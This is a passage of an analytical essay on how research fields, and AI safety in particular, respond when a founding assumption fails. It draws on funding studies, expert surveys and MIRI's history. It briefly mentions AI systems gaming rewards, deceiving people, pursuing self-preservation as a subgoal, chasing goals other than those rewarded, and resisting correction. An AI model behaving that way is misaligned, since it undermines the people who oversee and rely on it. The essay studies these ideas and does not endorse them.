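If changing direction is hard, a funder can try to pay scientists to do it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it sometimes sets money aside for a chosen subject and invites applications. Myers compared the wording of these invitations with scientists' earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare technical terms, and looked at who applied.

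The model accounted for competition, since a generous offer also attracts rivals and reduces each applicant's chance of winning. After this adjustment, a scientist needed about four times as much expected funding to change direction by one standard deviation. The abstract of the 2018 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "a qualitatively small difference".

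Myers illustrates the scale with a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, ordered from most to least similar and spaced about one standard deviation apart, are a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. An outsider would see all three as much the same subject.

The amount of money on offer somewhat influenced who applied, but much less than how well the subject fitted a scientist's past work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the invitation had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

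Part of the cost of changing direction is equipment, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. The rest comes from scientists' specialised knowledge and from what they like doing. The estimate may be too high for science in general, because NIH staff told Myers that they often use these invitations to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have left some of those gaps because they found the subjects unattractive.

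Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that targeted funding attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the high cost of redirecting them. If a funder's original assumption has failed, waiting for researchers to drift towards a better subject could therefore cost more than paying them to switch.

### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Among 12,935 eminent researchers, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They then took 3,076 small subfields in which these people had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists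 had survived.

They defined each subfield with an algorithm that matches papers by their words and subject headings. This let them include researchers who shared the star's interests but had never worked with the star. They excluded the star's own papers from the counts so that output would not fall simply because the star had stopped writing.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the increase had offset the decrease. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The growth came largely from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's existing competitors.

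The newcomers' work was often influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. The growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics and drew on ideas from elsewhere, but they seldom overturned its accepted ideas.

Azoulay and colleagues find little sign that the stars had deliberately kept people out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, since the effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent one. Weaker evidence suggests that the star's collaborators could still discourage newcomers when they controlled funding or journals, or formed a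 close group.

This result and the pivot penalty can both hold, even though outsiders did very well here. Azoulay and colleagues measured how many highly cited papers outsiders added after a death, not an outsider's chance of writing one. That number can rise while the average outsider still does worse than the average insider. The outsiders also may not have moved very far from their earlier work, since someone can enter a new subfield while citing mostly familiar journals.

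The deaths of star scientists are good evidence that a field's direction can depend on who is in it as well as on what the evidence supports. They are weaker evidence that the field had been on the wrong path, because the newcomers would presumably have published elsewhere if the star had lived, and Azoulay and colleagues do not measure what other fields lost when the newcomers moved. The study also cannot show how quickly a living leader gives up a failed assumption, because the deaths did not refute anyone's theory. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier studies of scientific revolutions that found little support for the belief that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices.

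### What citations miss

Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, since valuable papers can go uncited and popular ones can be wrong. The working paper by Hill and colleagues partly addresses this problem with measures from outside academia. Patents were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Patents with the largest pivots were also worth 29% less, judging by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted. These figures make it unlikely that the penalty is only academic snobbery, but inventors and shareholders have little reason to value research that prevents a disaster.

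Another problem with the three-year comparison is that someone who moves permanently will soon have recent papers in the new subject, so their later work will count as a small pivot. The penalty therefore applies mostly to the first papers after a move. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially". Whether a move helps a scientist over a whole career also depends on how long they stay in the new subject, which these figures don't measure.

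Many large pivots may not be changes of direction. A statistician who helps with one medical paper gets a high pivot score for it but may never work on the subject again. If people put less effort into such side projects, some of the penalty is a poor guide to what would happen to a researcher who moved wholeheartedly. Comparing papers by the same author does not solve this problem.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the working paper, summarized in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025). The reviewer praised the paper's data and breadth but thought it neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the rewards might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the measure might work better if it used fields instead of journals.

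Hill and colleagues have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they use 154 fields instead of journals. But counting one paper's citations for longer does not capture the later papers it made possible, so the complaint about neglected benefits is still valid.

### Preprints, conferences and forum posts

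AI safety researchers publish much of their work as forum posts and as preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal or conference has accepted them. Hill and colleagues' data include about a million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots reached formal publication, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest did. Failing to publish formally would matter less in AI safety if employers and funders read the preprints anyway. The data don't include forum posts, so a researcher who had written only forum posts would not appear in them.

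The measure also works poorly for AI. Computer scientists publish many of their best papers at conferences, and the databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal. A researcher who cited papers from the 2018 and 2019 meetings of one conference and then cites only papers from the 2020 meeting would get a pivot of 1 without having changed subject. The larger areas of computer science show the usual penalty, but three small ones are among the few fields where papers with larger pivots appear to do better. Hill and colleagues suspect this is because of how the databases treat proceedings.

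Preprints could cause the opposite error. If the database treats a preprint server as one journal, someone could move from agent foundations to experiments on language models, cite the same server throughout, and appear not to have changed direction. That would hide the kind of move that matters most when an architecture assumption fails.

The need to learn a new subject probably carries over to AI research better than the numbers do. A mathematician who takes up experiments on language models has to learn engineering and a new literature, and will probably do weaker work for a while. But the mathematician has no expensive laboratory to abandon, so Myers's fourfold figure may not apply. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or with enormous shared projects, such as particle physics. Agent foundations resembles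 pure mathematics in this respect, and work that needs access to the largest AI models has something in common with particle physics.

AI may also have changed the penalty for moving to a new area since these studies collected their data. Models that can explain an unfamiliar literature ought to make the move easier, but FQxI's *Risky Business* (2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in which James Evans and colleagues found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, which could also make staying in a familiar field more rewarding.

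The methods of Myers and of Azoulay and colleagues may be easier to adapt to AI safety than the pivot measure, because they compare the words in documents rather than the journals those documents cite. A similar comparison could follow a researcher from forum posts to preprints to conference papers. It would show who changed direction and by how much, but judging whether the change was worthwhile would require a measure of success other than citations.

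## Interviews, surveys and text studies of the AI safety field

Publication records can show that a researcher changed subject, but not what future the researcher had in mind. Outside scholars have tried to find that out by interviewing people in AI safety and reading their forums, and people inside the field have surveyed their colleagues.

### Four routes from a forecast to a job

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying who worked on AI safety and why. They started with grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries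 to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Ahmed and colleagues use an imagined computer science student to illustrate how the AI safety community recruits people. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and online debates about AI, and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and realises how far one community has guided these decisions. Ahmed and colleagues say many real people take a similar path. They trace the community's influence through four channels: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

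The jobs that career advisers recommend depend on the future they expect. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, a podcast interview from 2024, Ahmed describes how the careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival will rate AI safety as very important. Ahmed objects that the field is no longer neglected, because it has received so much money. A supporter could reply that the field is still small relative to the problem, but that reply also depends on what one expects AI to do.

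The advice may also favour certain kinds of work. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that 80,000 Hours gives more attention to researchers than to people who start organisations.

Forecasts add urgency. Ahmed says that people post research on forums without peer review and that others build on it very quickly because they think the matter is so pressing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that these researchers built their own intellectual world and so escaped some of academia's baggage, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

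Research papers turn scenarios into technical problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* connects three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to earlier thought experiments. It links harmful side effects to Nick Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paper clips, reward gaming to Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive machines, and the supervision problem to the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. A student can work on side effects without believing the paper-clip story, so such papers can attract people who would reject the original scenario.

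In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead explained that the FTX Future Fund would pay between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. The fund seems to have been open to outside views, since it wanted help testing its own beliefs, but even a sceptic had to spend time on its questions to compete. FTX then went bankrupt, which made payment very unlikely, and Beckstead suggested that entrants save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, which was interested in the same questions.

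Ahmed found most interviewees earnest, though not all were effective altruists or longtermists. Some people Ahmed met wore effective altruism clothing but said they only liked the community. This fits the idea from the sociology of expectations that a field can gain momentum even if many participants are only moderately convinced.

The study shows how an expectation about AI's future could reach someone choosing a career, but not how often it changes their choice. To measure this, Ahmed and colleagues would have needed to compare similar students who did and did not encounter the community. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, also announced a second project by the team, on alignment researchers' daily work.

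### Whether arguments change experts' minds

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the project.

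For this survey, AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for four of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
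| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first two statements are about timelines and architecture. Safety researchers were more inclined than the others to think that AGI was near enough to matter and that existing methods could produce it. People who already hold these beliefs have more reason to join the field, so the difference doesn't show that working in it gave them the beliefs. The safety group was also tiny. Its published averages are all consistent with seven respondents, so one unusual respondent could have moved them noticeably.

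Some respondents were concerned about catastrophe without expecting AGI soon. Across all respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

Field also asked about technical terms, and about 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks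 AGI is remote has little reason to read about it.

Field tested whether arguments change minds by having respondents rate the nine statements before and after one of four short readings, assigned at random. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

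Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts have stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. However, each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 per reading. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between the readings.

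Events that contradict an assumption may also change experts' views more than essays do. Field cites a larger survey in which the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI.

### A ranking with a deadline built in

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to tell funders which technical research would do the most good. They divided this research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. They found many of these researchers through the papers they used as examples of each area. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

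Respondents gave areas separate scores out of 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if success in it would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score.

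Research on predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 5 × 4.25 = 21.25. But only three people had rated its importance, and a fourth rating of 3 would have lowered that average from 5 to 4.5 and dropped the area to joint fourth. Another area near the top, detecting abilities that a model has hidden or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings on each scale. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and they describe the results as directional.

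The two-year limit matters more for lock-in than the small sample does. It amounts to a timeline assumption, because research that needs ten years will look intractable however valuable it might be. For example, work on finding information that a model contains but does not output scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recognise the problem and list such areas separately for funders who can wait. They also took their areas largely from a review of safety problems in large language models, so a funder who follows the ranking is betting both that timelines are short and that large language models will remain the relevant architecture.

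O'Brien and colleagues take it as a strong sign of opportunity that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. But they had invited many people because of their work in these areas and then asked them to rate what they knew best. Someone who has spent years on a problem probably thinks it is worth solving, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how many people were rating their own work.

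### Where the field ends

Any estimate of how many people changed direction depends on how AI safety is defined. Someone who moves from studying superintelligence to studying bias in hiring software has stayed in the field under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, but has left it if AI safety covers only catastrophic risks.

Expectations about the future help keep AI safety and AI ethics separate. Many people who study bias, privacy and accountability say they work on AI ethics, and some of them argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers on the safety side say that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to use when building a model.

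*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them, first by keyword and then with a language model, to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and each author by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

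That figure should be read with care, because 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with their own side. These two percentages agree exactly with the earlier figure if every collaboration counted was between two safety authors, between two ethics authors, or across the divide. So the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to one side. The divide among the rest is still real, since random pairing would have put only about 51% of those collaborations within a group.

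Keywords may also exaggerate the divide. Safety researchers call the study of a model's inner workings "interpretability", while ethics researchers often speak of "transparency". Roytburg and Miller themselves point out the overlap. So two people working on similar problems could fall into different groups because of the words they use.

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on where its boundary is drawn. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, about sixteen times the 2025 LessWrong estimate for technical research, but only 1,233 of them had more than one paper in the collection. The LessWrong estimate is therefore the better guide to how many people have built careers on AI safety. Funding totals also depend on the boundary, since Coefficient Giving's include security and fieldbuilding.

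*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, which probably attracts people who are unusually willing to engage with the other community. Even so, technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the other participants and placed less value on research with human subjects.

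Some interviewees thought the field was turning from hypothetical problems towards the ways people interact with AI. They may have been more likely than most to notice such a change, since people interested in human research were more likely to agree to an interview. Researchers also said they lacked time, money and access to participants, and many reported tension with mentors or institutions over their methods. Such obstacles could keep people on their existing work even after their expectations changed.

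### AGI as a promise

Other critics study the promise of AGI itself. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should stop using AGI as their overall goal because pursuing it worsens existing problems in AI research, including exaggerated claims and research groups' tendency to adopt the same approaches.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that vagueness about AGI helps its promoters. On this view, ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and soon passes, while "deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some uncertain date, so it is hard to show that the promise has failed.

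The public statements that Belsunces Gonçalves collects show a lot of disagreement. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. Definitions of AGI also vary. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on one that required $100 billion in profits.

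Belsunces Gonçalves infers that timelines often shift to suit funding rounds and competition, but the quotations don't establish this. They come from several people talking about different things, so much of the variation is ordinary disagreement. Better evidence would be one executive's forecasts over several years, compared with the dates when the company was raising money. Legg's forecast is also quite specific, which counts against the claim that it is impossible to check.

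Belsunces Gonçalves also mistakenly places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman testified to the US Senate. By the dates given for the two events, the letter came almost eight weeks before the testimony.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times as long). Barkett finds the same four techniques in both. The writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions, present AGI as the next step in history, mention risks without letting them affect the conclusion, and make AI companies seem essential without discussing their commercial interests.

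The close reading supports much of this. Altman sums up decades of contested research as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund it. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then suggests AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Barkett's treatment of caution is less convincing. Barkett counts both Altman's single sentence about risk and Amodei's long qualifications as ways of making the prediction more persuasive, so it is hard to see what an honest warning would look like. Barkett does suggest checking whether an admission of uncertainty narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's essay may pass that test, since it discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments.

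Barkett also infers that the essays resemble each other because the two companies occupy similar positions. But two essays of the same kind, both by chief executives, are not enough to separate the effect of a company's position from the conventions of such essays. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the similarity and does not claim to show that readers were persuaded.

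The survey by O'Brien and colleagues offers a little evidence of how readers use AI executives' predictions. The survey is meant to guide funders, and its introduction cites predictions by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to explain why safety research is urgent. It also cites technical research on AI progress.

### When an influential expectation is right

An expectation can organise a whole research field and still be correct. French officials' hopes for hybrid maize organised one, and the harvests exceeded those hopes. Evidence that a community spread a belief, or that a company profited from it, does not show that the belief is false. Critics of AI safety also have communities, conferences and careers, and both sides' arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

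Some evidence now favours the people who expected rapid progress. In October 2026, AI systems produced algorithms that disproved complexity theorists' hypotheses. These algorithms fall well short of Field's definition of AGI, but anyone with the right training can check them, whatever the companies' motives.

People who predict AI progress correctly may still not know what to do about it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees no clear evidence that the AI safety movement has improved the course of AI. The commenter also doubts that the movement deserves much credit for public concern, since films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before.

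A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, since investors who expect large neural networks to lead to AGI will pay for bigger ones. But hydrogen cars and the French breeder reactor did not succeed on schedule despite money and enthusiasm, so investment alone is a poor explanation of AI's progress.

### No study of the same people before and after

None of these studies follows the same researchers before and after an assumption failed. Field questioned people twice, but only minutes apart. Field and O'Brien's team collected anonymous responses, so nobody can match those responses to what the same people say later.

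In the Overthink interview, Ahmed wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time was up, and whether they would have "some new excuse". The interview was in 2024, so the earliest deadline is 2027. Interviewers could still record what such people expect and are working on now, then interview them again after their deadlines pass.

Repeating a survey with new respondents would not show whether individual researchers had changed. The researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues had worked in the field for 4.4 years on average, so a typical respondent started after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. When a field grows this fast, its average opinion can change because newcomers arrive with different assumptions, even if every existing member carries on as before.

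The co-authorship data include names and dates, so researchers could make a first attempt by comparing what each of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers published before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But the collection begins in 2020 and leaves out forum posts, as well as preprints that never reached a conference. It would therefore miss many people who committed to an agenda before language models became important.

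## Organisations' own records: agendas designed before large language models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, employed many of the people who committed to an AI safety agenda before language models became important. For more than a decade it has published its plans, budgets and ratings of its own progress. MIRI wrote these documents partly to attract donors, and they leave out much of its research. But because MIRI wrote them at the time, they show what its leaders expected before knowing the outcome.

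### Agent foundations

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which then had a different name. For years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. They turned to mathematical research in 2013 and published an agenda for agent foundations in 2014.

One problem on the agenda was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Before anyone works out the millionth digit of the square root of 2, it seems reasonable to give it a 10% chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the probability must be either 0 or 1. A machine that hasn't had time to compute the digit needs a probability in between. In 2016 MIRI researchers found a method, called logical induction, that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time. Another problem was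 how a machine could trust a successor to keep its goals if the successor was too clever for it to predict in detail.

Both problems arise for any machine that reasons, however people build it. MIRI chose such general problems deliberately. It explained in a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum that its staff did not know which kind of AI would come first, so one of their strategies was to look for ideas that would apply to several kinds.

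In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI was pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed methods with firmer theoretical principles than machine learning had. It hoped to interest AI developers in designs that were easier to understand, so its agenda depended more on persuading them to build AI differently than on forecasting how they would build it.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, examined this work in 2016. Its four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed recent papers, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that the output it had reviewed was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

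All four advisers had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which started from machine learning, so they were judging a rival approach. Paul Christiano, one of the four, was nevertheless the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, a third of what it would have given each year if the review had gone well. It wanted a range of approaches in the field and admitted that few people were qualified to judge this one.

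### A machine-learning agenda, then a search for an alternative

MIRI was already hedging in 2016, when it planned to spend about half its research effort on an agenda that assumed advanced AI would be broadly similar to the machine learning of the day (MIRI, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out that agenda's eight areas of research on giving learning systems the right objectives and on preventing harm when the objectives are slightly wrong. A participant in a discussion of MIRI's fundraising appeal described the assumed scenario as fairly pessimistic, with little time left and AI that was no more principled than deep learning.

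The machine-learning agenda did not go well. Every year Soares, then MIRI's executive director, rated the institute's research progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the ratings with earlier predictions. The agenda fell mainly within two research areas. Soares had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but he rated them 1 and 2. The area that included logical induction got a 5. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI cut back the machine-learning agenda because it seemed less tractable than the others, and that the people working on it moved to other projects.

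MIRI thus cut the agenda whose assumption about architecture would soon look right, though its leaders had seen reasons to expect this. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner than they had expected, which made it more likely to resemble existing machine learning. But a relevant problem isn't worth much effort if nobody can make progress on it, and MIRI's ratings suggested that its own researchers couldn't.

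Its largest new investment was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Developers measure the error in a network's output, calculate how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. After a huge number of these steps the network performs well, but nobody has chosen the method it uses.

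Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, argued that a system trained this way might pursue goals that differ from the ones its developers rewarded. The usual comparison is with evolution, which favoured genes that spread, yet produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Soares thought systems built on principles similar to those used in 2018 would remain too opaque to align, even if researchers greatly improved their reliability.

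MIRI therefore looked for a new foundation for AI that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and direct. Its researchers also tried to find transparent forms of reasoning without returning to old-fashioned symbolic AI, and to study alignment problems by writing software. They kept most results private, partly to avoid speeding up dangerous AI.

Soares did not expect the new methods to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use, and wrote that they would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. This left a large gap in the plan, because even if the research succeeded, companies would have had to accept a slower or less convenient method for the sake of safety, or somebody would have had to make them.

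### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2020 MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He offered three possible causes and did not know which was right:

- MIRI had carried out the project badly.
- The problem was inherently too difficult.
- The underlying theory was wrong.

He also thought progress was too slow for the time remaining before AGI.

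If MIRI carried out the work badly, another group could try the same idea. If the problem was very difficult, it might need more people or several more decades. Only a flawed theory would be a good reason for everyone to give up. Because MIRI kept the work secret, outsiders could not examine it and decide which of the three causes was responsible.

The secrecy may have been part of the trouble. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He also found it unclear what was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something good enough.

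Some of the staff who had worked on the project left, some tried to rescue it and others began different experiments. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals. They had dropped their agenda but stayed within the same paradigm, because their view of the problem had not changed.

### From research to public warnings

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and began moving into communications and governance research in 2023. By the end of 2024, it had concluded that alignment research everywhere had gone far too slowly and that a catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024).

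The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI's newsletter says that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller. By then MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a governance team drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but it did only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a news commentary service. The service also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, which MIRI hopes will make readers more interested in the risk of extinction (MIRI, *Announcing*,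 2026).

| Year | Main activity | Spending | Large grants and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Agent foundations | $1.65 million | |
| 2017 | Agent foundations and the new directions | $2.1 million | $3.75 million over three years from Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | The search for an alternative to gradient descent | $7.7 million | $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | Looking for a new plan | $5.4 million | |
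| 2025 | Communications and governance | about $7.1 million | |
| 2026 | Communications and governance | about $8 million (forecast) | $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 largely because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* adds that its advisers' opinions overall still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. Its 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received, and MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Eight months after announcing that grant, MIRI reported that its main project had failed.

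MIRI spent nearly as much in 2025, when it was mainly warning people about AI, as it had in 2020, when it was trying to make AI safe. It could change course because the 2017 and 2019 grants were for general support and because it had built up large reserves by 2021. Unlike Rosen's group at SRI, which had to persuade ARPA before it could move to robots, MIRI did not have to seek donors' support for its new plan until the end of 2025.

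MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had mixed results. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it brought in $3.4 million of a hoped-for $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Of the roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the money donors gave directly. MIRI had 745 donors in 2017, but that figure covers a whole year in which a cryptocurrency boom made many of its supporters richer. The two large gifts that arrived in early 2026 matter far more to MIRI's budget than the fundraiser does.

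### MIRI and the four questions

MIRI stated its assumptions about AI architecture in advance, and more clearly than anyone in the earlier historical cases except the complexity theorists. It wrote down the assumptions about future AI behind the machine-learning agenda, and why the 2017 researchers wanted to avoid gradient descent. It was vaguer about what would make agent foundations a bad investment, but Open Philanthropy's review provided a test, which was whether deep learning produced transformative AI early.

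MIRI also admitted promptly that its 2017 projects had failed, less than four years after starting them, but this did not mean admitting that an assumption was wrong. Its leaders had feared that deep learning would lead to AGI, so the success of language models did not contradict that fear. That success did make their preferred solution less likely, because companies now had even less reason to look for an alternative to gradient descent.

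The organisation kept most of its money when people left. The agent foundations team left four years after GPT-3 appeared and about a year and a half after ChatGPT, so the length of the delay depends on when the failure became visible. By either measure, the delay was short compared with the 18 years France took to reclassify Superphénix.

The organisation adapted more than some of its researchers did. Demski continued with the same research programme after leaving, partly because people inside and outside MIRI advised him to. He asked for donations online, and he later secured funding for 2025 and 2026, according to *Understanding Trust project update*. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, with room for about 35 people. Demski may have been better at this work than at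 anything else, so his decision to continue is weak evidence of lock-in.

MIRI's documents are most reliable about the period in which they were written. In 2025, MIRI wrote that its main focus from 2000 until about 2022 had been technical research. But Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI had mainly done communications work for several years before shifting to technical research in 2013. If that is right, MIRI's recent change was partly a return to communications work, which its own summary leaves out.

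### Assistance games

Other researchers designed agendas for machines that pursue explicit goals. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, worried about machines that are certain of their objectives, because such a machine has no reason to let anyone correct it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. The machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but doesn't know what they are, so it treats the person's behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

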